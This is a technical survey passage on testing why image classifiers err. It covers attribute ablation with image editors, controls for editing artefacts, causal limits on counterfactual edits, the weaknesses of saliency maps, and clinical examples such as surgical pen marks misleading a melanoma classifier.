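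Failed edits also distort the repair rate. Suppose that removing snow would correct 40% of a set of errors, but the editor removes it from only half of the images. If the failed edits correct nothing, the measured repair rate will be about 20%. Discarding the failed edits avoids this underestimate, but the remaining images may not be typical, because a thin layer of snow is probably easier to remove than a deep one. Investigators should therefore report how many images they discarded.

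Replacing a whole background can also add parts of the object to it. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) tested DeepFill, an inpainting model of the time. DeepFill realistically filled the hole left by a removed object, but when it had to generate the background around a bird, it sometimes added feathers or beaks. Newer editors may not do this, but replacing the snow around a husky with grass is the same kind of task, so the grass is worth checking for bits of fur.

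### How well current editors preserve the rest of the image

One way to measure preservation is to compare the original and edited images only outside the edited region. *SR-Edit* (2026) does this with structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The older editor InstructPix2Pix scored 0.76 and the more recent Qwen-Image-Edit scored 0.87, so both changed areas they should have left alone. Adding a correction step raised the scores to 0.86 and 0.94.

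Copying the original pixels back into every area outside the edit removes these changes. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) does this with a mask, much as Jeanneret and colleagues do in ACE. But copying may leave a seam along the edge of the mask, and it cannot help with an attribute such as dusk, which affects the whole picture.

A general ranking of editors is a poor guide to preservation. He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *From Evaluation to Evolution*, tested 15 current configurations on complicated requests, using a checklist for each image. GPT-Image-2 had the best overall score for editing single images, 4.076 out of 5. The overall score is

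$$0.6\,S_{edit}+0.2\,S_{preservation}+0.2\,S_{quality}$$

minus a penalty for errors on some specialised tasks. An attractive image that made the requested change perfectly and preserved nothing else would therefore score 4.0 if no penalty applied, almost as much as the best editor's average. For ablation, the separate preservation score is more useful than the overall one.

Measures of preservation also give conflicting results. *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing* (2026) compared ways of running the same editor, using both SSIM and a language model, GPT-4.1, that rated unnecessary changes from 0 to 10. With one editor, a new procedure lowered SSIM by 0.039, a highly significant drop, while the rating fell by 0.16, which could easily have been chance. Neither score shows whether a classifier will respond to small pixel changes that the language model misses, so the investigator has to run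 the classifier on a control edit.

Preservation gets worse when one edit follows another. *ACEdit* (2026) put images through chains of ten edits and had a vision-language model rate how well the final image preserved what should have stayed the same. The unmodified editor scored 3.03 out of 5, and the paper's proposed method scored 3.85. An investigator testing combinations of attributes should therefore start each version from the original photograph instead of editing the previous version. When a chain is unavoidable, it helps to compare every new version with the original, as *ConserveEdit* (2026) does, so that small errors cannot build up unnoticed.

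### Traces of the editor

An edited image can look perfect and still contain traces of the editor, such as slight smoothing or a faint regular pattern, that change the classifier's output. Russo and colleagues tried to rule this out for OCCAM by reporting a low Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID passes the original and the edited images through a neural network and compares the resulting lists of numbers:

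$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the averages for the two collections, and $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ describe how the numbers vary within each one.

FID compares the edited images with the originals as two collections, so it doesn't check each edited image against its own original. If an editor shuffled the collection so that every photograph was replaced by a different one, the two collections would be identical and the FID would be zero, yet the classifier's answer might change on every image. FID can also miss less extreme faults. Removing a beak leaves most of the pixels unchanged, so the edited image will resemble the original whatever the inpainting model puts in the hole.

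OCCAM's results show that FID is insensitive. The distance was only 0.76, although removing a concept nearly halved a ResNet50's confidence on average. A low FID therefore cannot show that smaller, accidental changes had no effect. FID also uses a different network from the classifier under investigation, and the two may respond to different traces.

A control edit, here inpainting a similar patch that lacks the concept, is a better test because it uses the classifier itself. The investigator can easily avoid some traces by saving the original and edited images at the same resolution and in the same file format, and by passing the original through the editor's compression and decompression before measuring anything.

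### Changes that belong to the attribute

Some accompanying changes are not mistakes. A person who starts to smile often opens their mouth, and an editor that kept the mouth shut would rule out many ordinary smiles. A small causal graph makes the connection explicit, with each arrow pointing from a cause to its effect:

$$\text{smiling}\rightarrow\text{mouth open}\rightarrow\text{image}\qquad\qquad\text{smiling}\rightarrow\text{image}$$

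The smile changes the image both through the mouth and directly, for instance in the cheeks and eyes. Rasal and colleagues used this graph for their celebrity photographs, and whenever they changed the smile, they set the mouth to match.

*Causal-Adapter* (2026) does the same for other attributes. The user supplies a causal graph of the attributes, and the system follows its arrows to apply the consequences of an edit. When it makes a face older, for example, it can also change the beard and hairline, whereas a non-causal editor would try to change only the age. The result depends on the graph, so omitting the arrow from age to baldness will produce a different edited image.

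The right version depends on the question. Suppose an activity classifier labels an image of a smiling person listening to music as "singing". The scores below are invented.

| Version of the photograph | Log-odds of "singing" over "listening" |
|---|---|
| Smiling, mouth open (original) | 2.0 |
| Not smiling, mouth closed | −0.5 |
| Not smiling, mouth open | 1.5 |

Removing the smile and closing the mouth lowers the score by 2.5, the total effect of the smile, and corrects the label. Removing the smile while keeping the mouth open lowers the score by only 0.5, the direct effect, and the label stays wrong. The other 2.0 comes from closing the mouth.

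The total effect is enough to tell whether the classifier would have made this error if the person had not been smiling. A developer who wants to correct the classifier needs both figures. With only the total effect, the developer might collect more photographs of smiling listeners, when photographs of open-mouthed people who are not singing would help more.

Replacing an object also raises the question of which other changes belong to the attribute. *ConserveEdit* allows an edit that replaces a lamp to change the lamp's shadow and reflection, but not a face or a distant object. Snow reflects light onto the underside of a dog, so replacing it with grass should arguably darken the fur there. According to *PreserveReward* (2026), an automatic judge has to interpret the instruction and the whole scene to tell a necessary change from an unintended one. It is best to decide which changes belong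 to the attribute before making the edit. Otherwise, an investigator can excuse almost any side effect as a natural consequence.

### Why data alone cannot determine the right edit

Pan and Bareinboim (2024) proved in *Counterfactual Image Editing* that images and labels alone almost never determine how a photograph would have looked if one attribute had been different. Two generators can match the training data perfectly and still edit the same photograph differently, so even a good generator trained on many labelled photographs can almost never learn from them which changes belong together. Pan and Bareinboim also proved that adding the correct causal graph does not solve the problem in general.

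Their example is an invented population in which 40% of old people and 20% of young people have grey hair. An editor has to make a young man without grey hair look old. At least three accounts of the population fit the data, and each gives a different probability that he should turn grey:

- Age affects hair colour, and whether someone is grey when young has no bearing on whether they would be grey when old. The probability is then 40%.
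- Age does not affect hair colour. A hidden factor makes the same people both older and more likely to be grey, so making this man older would leave his hair as it is. The probability is 0%.
- One person in five is grey at any age, and ageing turns a quarter of the others grey. This also makes 40% of old people grey, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, but the probability for this man is 25%.

A causal graph with an arrow from age to hair colour and no hidden common cause of the two rules out the second account. It does not distinguish the first account from the third, because both have the same arrows.

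The graph does narrow the range. Between 20% and 40% of the population would be grey when old but not when young. Dividing by the 80% who are not grey when young gives a probability between 25% and 50% for this man. If ageing never removes grey hair, the probability is exactly 25%. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) lists more general assumptions that give an exact answer, such as having no hidden common causes together with unobserved factors that always push the outcome in the same direction. Collecting more photographs of the same kind would not confirm these assumptions.

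Attributes without labels are a further difficulty. If half of young people and half of old people smile, the data fit equally well whether ageing has no effect on smiling or makes every smiling person stop and every unsmiling person start.

Pan and Bareinboim's solution constrains only the features that the user names, such as age and gender. It keeps the probabilities for those features within the range that the data and the graph allow, but everything else may vary. This is useful for producing plausible pictures but risky for ablation, because a feature the user didn't name may be what changes the classifier's output.

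The proof concerns what a photograph would have looked like if the world had been different, so it does not affect the many ablations that don't depend on that. Because a classifier accepts any picture, an investigator can decide what two versions should contain, such as the same dog in the same light on snow and on grass, and compare the outputs. The result applies to those two pictures. But the investigator cannot claim that an edited image is the correct one on the grounds that a realistic generator produced it.

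### A checklist for edited images

1. Make control edits with the same tool and of about the same size, repeat them with different random noise, and subtract their average effect.
2. Repeat the test with a second editor. When Liu and colleagues trained a search model on edited images, the share of text queries with a correct first result ranged from 43.9% to 46.4%, depending on the editor. Without any edited images it was 44.2%, so the weakest editor made the model slightly worse. Agreement between editors is weaker evidence if they learned from similar photographs.
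3. Run an independent attribute detector on both versions. It should be neither part of the editor nor the classifier under investigation, and it should check the attributes that ought to stay the same as well as the named one. Detectors make mistakes too: in Agarwal and colleagues' study, a small check by people suggested a smaller improvement than the automatic detector had found.
4. Have people compare each edited image with its original before anyone sees the classifier's new output. If they discard bad edits afterwards, they may unintentionally keep the ones that support their hypothesis.
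5. Use real photographs where possible, as Penzel and Denzler did with their toys. Someone with access to the husky can photograph it on snow and on grass. If that is impossible, existing photographs with and without the attribute can at least show whether the errors follow the same pattern, though they provide only a correlation.

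## Comparison with saliency maps

For a careful ablation, someone has to name the attribute, make the edit and its controls, and inspect the results. A saliency map needs only the photograph and the classifier, and software can produce some kinds in a fraction of a second. If saliency maps reliably marked the causes of errors, most of the work of ablation would be unnecessary.

### How the main maps work

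The simplest map is the gradient of the class's logit $z_c$ with respect to each pixel value $x_i$:

$$M_i(x)=\frac{\partial z_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

A saliency map gives each pixel a value that measures how fast the logit would change if that pixel changed slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the values for all pixels, but the map is usually speckled. SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation are variants that produce cleaner-looking maps. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many copies of the picture with random noise added, and Guided Backpropagation sets negative values to zero during the backward pass.

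A gradient can be close to zero even where a pixel matters. If the snow has already pushed the "wolf" score as high as it will go, slightly less snow changes nothing. Integrated Gradients therefore starts from a baseline image $\bar x$, often plain black, fades the photograph in, and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$IG_i(x)=(x_i-\bar x_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial z_c\big(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

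The pixel scores add up to the difference between the logit for the photograph and the logit for the baseline. If the "wolf" logit is 5 for the photograph and 1 for the black baseline, the scores add up to 4. The factor in front of the integral is zero wherever the photograph matches the baseline, so with a black baseline, a husky's black fur scores zero however much the classifier uses it.

Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, which consists of many coarse grids. Each grid $A^k$ records how strongly the network responds to one kind of pattern at each position. Grad-CAM weights each grid by its average gradient and adds them up:

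$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad M=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Here *Z* is the number of positions, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The grid may have only 7 by 7 cells, so the enlarged map shows soft blobs instead of outlines.

Perturbation methods are ablation without names. Occlusion slides a grey patch across the photograph and records how far the logit falls at each position. This is the effect as Wang and Lu define it, with a patch in place of an attribute. LIME divides the picture into patches of similar colour, hides random combinations of them, and fits a simple formula to the classifier's outputs:

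$$f(x_s)\approx w_0+\sum_j w_j s_j$$

The value $s_j$ is 1 if patch *j* is visible and 0 if not, and the weights $w_j$ form the map. SHAP also hides parts of the picture, but estimates a Shapley value for each. All these methods have to fill the hidden parts with something, so the missingness bias that Jain and colleagues measured can affect them.

### Places and properties

| Method | What gets a score | Access needed | Classifier runs per photograph | Attribute names needed |
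|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Pixels | Gradients | One | No |
| Integrated Gradients | Pixels | Gradients | Tens | No |
| Grad-CAM | Cells of a coarse grid | Gradients and internal activity | One | No |
| Occlusion | Patches | Output scores | One per patch | No |
| LIME | Patches of similar colour | Output scores | A hundred or more | No |
| Attribute ablation | Named attributes | Output scores | A few per attribute, plus the image editing | Yes |

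Every map in the table scores locations in the image, so a map that highlights a misclassified husky's fur doesn't show whether the fur's colour, texture or length caused the error. An investigator can distinguish these by bleaching, smoothing and trimming the fur in separate edits. But testing only those three attributes won't reveal the effect of a watermark in the corner, which a map could highlight without anyone having suspected it.

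Saliency maps are also poorly suited to explaining errors caused by a missing attribute. A purse without a buckle has no buckle pixels to mark, but an image editor can add a buckle to see whether the classifier's output changes.

Saliency maps usually explain the score of a single class, but an error involves two. This is easy to fix by computing the map for $z_{wolf}-z_{husky}$ instead of $z_{wolf}$. The map then marks the places that favour the wrong class over the right one.

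### Maps that hardly depend on the classifier

A convincing saliency map may have little to do with the network it is meant to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. The randomised network no longer recognises anything, so its maps should change.

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the experimenters destroyed parts of the network. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, and from its combination with Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same however much of the network they destroyed, and looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a classifier.

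With Integrated Gradients, the bird was still visible in the map after several blocks of layers had lost their trained weights, but the ranking of pixels from most positive to most negative lost all relation to the original almost as soon as the top layers changed. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the image remains visible in the map, and a viewer who looks only at the outline would not notice that evidence for the class had become evidence against it.

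In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing general about what a handwritten 0 looks like. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for its label.

These tests can only rule methods out. Grad-CAM passed, which means its maps depend on what the network has learned, but they could still mark the wrong part of the picture.

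### Tests with a planted cause

Checking whether a saliency map marks the right part of an image requires a classifier whose reasons are known. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built such a test and found that some methods tend to credit irrelevant features. But Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, argue that a planted object that matches the label may not be what the classifier uses. If the background also matches the label, the classifier can rely on it alone, and a map that ignores the object would be right.

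To close this loophole, Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned photographs of easily confused bird species to two classes, so that the bird no longer predicted the label. They then altered part of every image in one class by blurring it, changing its brightness or hue, or adding noise or a watermark. A classifier can do well on such data only by detecting the alteration. Of 100 classifiers, 70 were more than 95% accurate.

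For these 70, nearly all of a map's total score should fall inside the altered region. No method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69%, but the region covered 40% of the image on average, so a map of random scores would have averaged 40%. The methods also marked a watermark better when its presence was the clue than when its absence was, so a person reading the map for the class without the watermark could easily be misled.

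Zhou and colleagues note that if an artefact is known in advance, one can compare images with and without it, which is attribute ablation. People use saliency maps to look for artefacts they did not anticipate. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested that use in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. To confirm that a classifier relied on the signal, they tested its sufficiency by adding it to other images. They counted the classifier as faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the planted signal, and as sound if fewer than 10% did for any of the signals.

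They then compared each map of a tagged image with an ideal map that marks only the tag, using structural similarity (SSIM). These are the averages for dogs:

| Map | Classifier that relies on the tag | Classifier that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag almost equally well whether or not the classifier used it. The plain gradient map was slightly closer to the ideal for the classifier that ignored the tag. On hand X-rays the difference was larger (0.67 against 0.46 for Integrated Gradients), but false alarms are clearly a serious problem. If the map of a misclassified dog marks a tag, someone still has to remove the tag and see whether the label changes. The blurred background was even harder to detect, and none of the maps reliably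 revealed it.

To imitate an investigator who doesn't know what to look for, the researchers compared the faulty and sound classifiers' maps of untagged images. They concluded that the maps gave no warning, but this part of the evidence is weaker. Except for Guided Backpropagation, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, mostly weak by their own scale, so the maps did differ. The difference would be hard to use in practice, because the maps can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image and few investigators have a sound copy of their classifier for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another measure for the same situation and concludes, more hopefully, that some explanations may detect unknown spurious correlations.

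If something visible in a photograph caused the classifier's error, a saliency map of that photograph might mark it.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for one family of methods, the poor results have a more fundamental cause than badly designed maps. Methods in this family, which include Integrated Gradients and SHAP, are complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the output for the image and the average output for the baseline. Linearity means that if the classifier just adds up separate contributions from each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own contribution.

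Suppose that a classifier's "wolf" score depends only on the brightness of the background, which runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and that the photograph's background is at 0.6. In one classifier, the score rises steadily from 0 at black to 3 at 0.6 and keeps rising. In another, it rises from 0 at black to 4 at 0.5, then falls to 3 at 0.6 and keeps falling. With a black baseline, every complete method gives brightness an attribution of 3 in both classifiers, even though brightening the background slightly would raise the "wolf" score in the first and lower it in the second.

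The theorem generalises this. A user looks at the scores and decides between two descriptions of how the classifier behaves near the image, such as "sensitive to this feature" and "insensitive to it". Specificity is the worst-case probability of correctly accepting the first description, and sensitivity the worst-case probability of correctly accepting the second. Whatever rule the user follows,

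$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss gives 0.5 for each and so does equally well.

The proof assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the small range of values the user is asking about, as a black image nearly always does. It also assumes that the classifier comes from a family flexible enough to combine any given behavior near the image with different behavior elsewhere. Neural networks are that flexible, but linear models are not, and most methods give the right answer for linear models.

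The theorem describes the worst case, so the networks that people actually train might behave better. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of three small image collections and tried to predict how the output would respond to changes in single pixels. Integrated Gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing, and so did plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not cover. However, a single pixel is very different from an attribute, and a map that fails for single pixels may still highlight a whole field of snow.

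A proven exception is that the gradient correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change, but most attribute edits are far larger.

In the one-feature case, completeness guarantees only that the score of 3 is exactly how much the classifier's output would fall if the background turned black. When several features interact, even this no longer holds for each feature separately. Shapley values for named attributes have a similar weakness, as the two husky classifiers with identical values showed, although the theorem does not formally cover attributes that are either present or absent.

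As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose running the classifier on many altered inputs, which is the most basic form of ablation. This method comes with a guarantee if the output cannot change faster than some known rate. But they calculate that, for ten pixels of a watermark, detecting a 1% change in the output with over 90% sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 runs. Removing the whole watermark tests only one specific change, so it takes far fewer runs but doesn't show how the classifier would respond to a fainter watermark.

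### Removal as the reference answer

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) use ablation to evaluate saliency maps. They generated 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species, giving each species its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Because the images are computer-generated, they can omit a bird's beak without leaving a hole in the image. The training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak resembles images the classifier was trained on.

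The researchers measure a part's importance by how much the correct class's logit falls when they remove the part. They add up the saliency map's scores within each part and check how well the totals correlate with these falls. They also test whether the predicted label stays the same when they keep only the parts the map marks as important, and whether it changes when they remove those parts. They apply these and other tests to 24 combinations of network and explanation method.

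Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing one part at a time assumes that the network processes each part separately. If the beak and the tail are each enough to identify a species, a map that correctly marks both as important would score poorly. The dataset's main advantage also does not extend to existing classifiers, which were not trained on images with parts missing.

The noise test on RIVAL10's real photographs showed large differences between networks that did not appear in their saliency maps. The two methods may not measure the same thing, but someone who looked only at the maps would have thought the networks were more alike than they were.

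### The case for maps

Some of the evidence against maps comes from flawed tests. In the ROAR test, which removes the top-ranked pixels and retrains the network, many popular methods did no better than a random ranking. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026) that ROAR mishandles pixels with negative scores. A pixel can belong to the object and still have a negative score. For example, a pixel that adds 1 to the logit for "kite" and 2 to the logits for all other classes lowers the probability of "kite". ROAR removes such pixels last. In one example, the pixels left after 90% were removed still revealed the object, so a retrained network could recognise it, which made the map look bad.

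Cai and colleagues reversed the ROAR test by keeping the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them. In their Integrated Gradients example, the retrained network's accuracy was more than 20% higher than under ROAR, so the map had found useful pixels. When they removed pixels by the absolute value of their scores, accuracy fell 6% below the result for random removal, as it should with a good map. They still report limitations in some methods, and their defence does not apply to the tests with planted causes, which involve no retraining.

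Defenders can also point to faults that maps have exposed. The search behind Salient ImageNet is better evidence of this than the usual example, LIME's husky, where the experimenters had planted the fault. Singla and Feizi's crowd workers were not given a list of suspected faults. Heatmaps suggested where to look, for instance at the water around a drake, and the noise test then confirmed that ordinary classifiers relied on the water.

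Saliency maps seem most useful for choosing which parts of an image to edit and test. If a map highlights an irrelevant region, an investigator using it this way makes one unnecessary edit, but a developer who relies on the map alone may fix the wrong thing.

An edited image can also improve the map. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) work with medical images in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*. A black baseline can be badly misleading for these images because some diseases show up as an absence, such as missing normal pressure patterns in a recording of the oesophagus. The low values that indicate disease then match the baseline of zeros, so Integrated Gradients gives them almost no score.

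Geiger and colleagues instead use a generative model to produce a healthy version of the same image as the baseline. For the husky, the baseline would be the same dog on grass. The scores then add up to the effect of the edit, and any pixel the edit left unchanged gets exactly zero. They report more faithful maps on three medical datasets than with standard baselines, and better results than when they used the edited image itself as the explanation.

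The combination could help with entangled edits too. If the editor also made the husky's ears droop, and the droop affected the score, the map should mark the ears. Someone would still have to decide what to edit, though.

### How a cue's influence spreads inside the network

Wang and Lu's *Inference Dynamics*, which supplied the definition of an effect, is mainly about what happens to a cue after it has entered the network. Their experiment, applied to the husky, goes like this:

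1. Run the classifier on the photograph with snow and on an edited version without it, and save the internal activity after each layer.
2. Choose one layer. Keep the activity from the snowy run, but at the positions where the snow was, paste in the activity from the snow-free run.
3. Let the remaining layers finish the calculation and read off the "wolf" logit.
4. Go back to the intact runs and do the same for every other layer.

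They call the result withdrawability, the share of the edit's effect that the replacement at layer *l* reproduces:

$$W_l=\frac{z_c(x)-z_{l,c}^{wd}}{z_c(x)-z_c(x^{\setminus q})}$$

Here $z_{l,c}^{wd}$ is the logit after the replacement. Suppose the "wolf" logit is 5 with snow and 3 without. If replacing the activity at an early layer gives a logit of 3.2, withdrawability is 0.9. If replacing it at a late layer gives 4.8, withdrawability is 0.1.

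A second measure, locality, is the share of the total difference between the two runs that lies at the snow's original positions:

$$L_l=\frac{\sum_u M_l(u)\,\lVert h_l^+(u)-h_l^-(u)\rVert}{\sum_u \lVert h_l^+(u)-h_l^-(u)\rVert}$$

The sums run over all positions *u* in the layer, $h_l^+$ and $h_l^-$ are the activity with and without the cue, and $M_l$ is 1 at the cue's positions and 0 elsewhere.

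Wang and Lu tested a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer on UrbanCars and on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They call it "lock-in" when withdrawability stays at or below 0.2 for three layers in a row. Depth in the table runs from 0 for the first layer tested to 1 for the last.

| Images | Network | Locality fell first | Lock-in occurred | Median depth of lock-in |
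|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 0.61 |
| Birds | Vision Transformer | 88.5% | 93.1% | 0.57 |
| Cars | ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 86.2% | 0.66 |
| Cars | Vision Transformer | 82.9% | 89.4% | 0.62 |

In most images, traces of the cue began to spread to other positions while replacing the traces at the original positions still worked. Replacing them stopped having much effect somewhat past the middle of the network.

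Editing the snow out of a photograph prevents every layer from receiving it. Wang and Lu kept only images in which removing the cue from the input lowered the logit by at least 0.5, so input removal had an effect in every case they studied. The paper's subtitle, *Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed*, could suggest that such edits fail, but the failure occurs when the cue is removed from a late layer at its original location, after earlier layers have passed the information on.

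Part of the Vision Transformer result follows from the design. Besides the tokens for squares of the image, this network has a class token, which collects information from all the others and normally determines the label by itself. Wang and Lu never replaced the class token, so replacing image tokens after the last layer cannot change the label. The ResNet has no class token, so its results are more informative.

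The results of the layer experiment may matter for Grad-CAM, which reads the last convolutional layer. Wang and Lu point out that a map may still mark a cue after its location has stopped controlling the prediction. The reverse error also seems possible. If replacing the activations at the background's positions in a late layer barely changes the score, most of the background's influence has presumably moved to the bird's positions. A Grad-CAM map might then mark the bird even though the water behind it produced the score. This is an inference from the layer experiment, and checking it would require comparing Grad-CAM maps of the same images before and after the background is changed.

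Wang and Lu also built a correction method, Evidence Reset. A small network picks a layer before lock-in, and another replaces the activity at the cue's positions with an estimate of what it would have been without the cue. The method requires someone to supply the cue's outline. On the worst combination of bird and background, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 93.8%, averaged over the two kinds of network, and for cars it rose from 47.7% to 77.3%. Removing the cue from the input raised accuracy only to 85.7% for birds and 63.8% for cars. It also lowered accuracy on birds with their usual backgrounds from 98.1% to 93.0%, while Evidence Reset lowered it only to 97.2%.

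### What people learn from maps and edited images

An explanation can be faithful to the classifier without being useful to the person reading it. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, 2021) describes experiments in which people classified images with the help of an AI system. Saliency maps helped them no more than the most similar training images did. In telling dog breeds apart, people who saw the maps and worked with the AI did worse than the AI alone. Nguyen also found that the automatic scores researchers use to rank maps were a poor guide to how much the maps helped people.

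Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, compared maps with something closer to an edit. Their method takes a photograph and a second one that the classifier assigns to another class, and looks for the fewest regions to copy from the second into the first so that the label changes. It copies the network's internal activity for these regions instead of the pixels:

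$$f(I^*)=(1-a)\circ f(I)+a\circ P f(I')$$

In this formula, $f(I)$ and $f(I')$ are the activity for the two photographs, *a* marks the cells to replace, and *P* determines which cell of the second photograph goes where. For birds, the grid has 49 cells, so there are 2,401 possible single swaps. The method tries them all, keeps the best and repeats until the label changes. The label change took an average of 5.3 swaps between similar species and 7.4 between randomly chosen ones.

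The method can start from an error. In one example, the classifier had labelled a red-winged blackbird "bronzed cowbird", and the best swap towards the correct class copied in a red wing spot, which was hard to see in the original image. The result marks a place and leaves the viewer to name the property, as a saliency map does, but it also shows what the classifier would have needed there, so it can account for missing features.

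Goyal and colleagues tested whether seeing the swapped regions helps people learn by teaching 26 graduate students to tell pairs of bird species apart. Each session had nine training images and five test images. After a wrong answer in training, one group saw the swapped regions, another saw a Grad-CAM map, and a third learned only that the answer was wrong. On the test images, the swap group scored 78.77%, the Grad-CAM group 74.29% and the third group 71.09%. The advantage of swaps over no explanation reached a confidence level of only 87%, below the customary 95%, and the advantage over Grad-CAM reached only 51%, so the experiment gives little evidence that swaps teach better than Grad-CAM maps. It also measured how well students learned to recognise birds, not whether they understood the classifier's errors.

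*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) gives participants a task closer to diagnosis. They try to discover a classifier's biases from edited images or concept-based explanations. The images show invented animals made of blocks, and the attributes include the animal's colour, block shape, posture and background colour. Because the researchers control the biases, they can check the participants' answers. The design suits attribute ablation because the animal's colour and block shape occupy the same pixels, so a heatmap could not separate them.

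In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether people notice a faulty classifier. They showed 200 people the predictions of a dog-breed classifier and asked how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants knew that the classifier might rely on a spurious signal. The explanations included SmoothGrad maps, TCAV (which scores named concepts), and a ranking of the most influential training images. The table gives the median answers.

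| Explanation | Not warned, sound classifier | Not warned, faulty classifier | Warned, sound classifier | Warned, faulty classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations led unwarned participants to reject the faulty classifier, and that among warned participants only those shown TCAV, which named the concept, rejected it. That is correct, but SmoothGrad maps did make people more doubtful. Participants who saw them rated the faulty classifier a point lower than those who saw no explanation, whether or not they had received a warning.

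## Diagnoses in practice and attempts to repair the classifier

Doctors often mark a mole with a violet surgical pen before removing it. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler and colleagues tested whether such marks mislead a melanoma classifier. The classifier was approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 photographs taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifier for examining skin. The researchers photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas with and without pen marks. They also cropped the marks out of the pictures by hand.

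In the table, sensitivity is the share of melanomas the classifier detected, and specificity is the share of harmless moles it classified as harmless. The number of false alarms is calculated from the specificity. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen melanoma higher than a randomly chosen harmless mole.

| Photographs | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms among 107 moles | AUC |
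|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 100% | 45.8% | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink added 41 false alarms. It also seems to have raised the score of the one melanoma the classifier had missed without it above the threshold, so the classifier got that lesion right for a bad reason. This is unusually good evidence because the researchers drew on the skin itself, so the result can't be due to traces left by image editing.

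Cropping is a less precise edit. The cropped photographs produced 14 fewer false alarms than the unmarked ones, so cropping must have helped in some way besides removing the ink, perhaps by removing other misleading details around the mole. Cropping the unmarked photographs too would have shown the size of this extra effect.

The AUC fell only slightly, so marked melanomas still usually scored higher than marked moles. The ink apparently raised most scores, and many harmless moles crossed the unchanged threshold. A higher threshold would remove many false alarms, but it could also miss melanomas in unmarked photographs. Winkler and colleagues recommend keeping ink out of the photographs instead. They suggest that the classifier may have learned to associate ink with melanoma from training photographs in which melanomas were marked more often than moles.

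### Dermatologists describe the edits

The pen marks were easy to suspect. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues instead searched for attributes that nobody had listed in advance. They examined five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless lesions that look similar. Two came from smartphone apps and three from research or a competition.

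For each classifier, a separately trained GAN redrew photographs in two versions, one that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. Two dermatologists compared thousands of these pairs without knowing which version was which. They said which picture looked more like a melanoma and listed the differences in their own words. Both pictures in a pair came from the same GAN, so traces that it left in every picture could not explain the differences between the two.

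The researchers also corrected a fault in the method they had adapted. The earlier version trained the generator to imitate real photographs from the desired class. The generator might then remove hair from the skin because photographs classified as malignant tended to show less of it, even if hair had no effect on the classifier's output. In the new version, the generator only has to make the picture realistic, keep it similar to the original and change the classifier's output.

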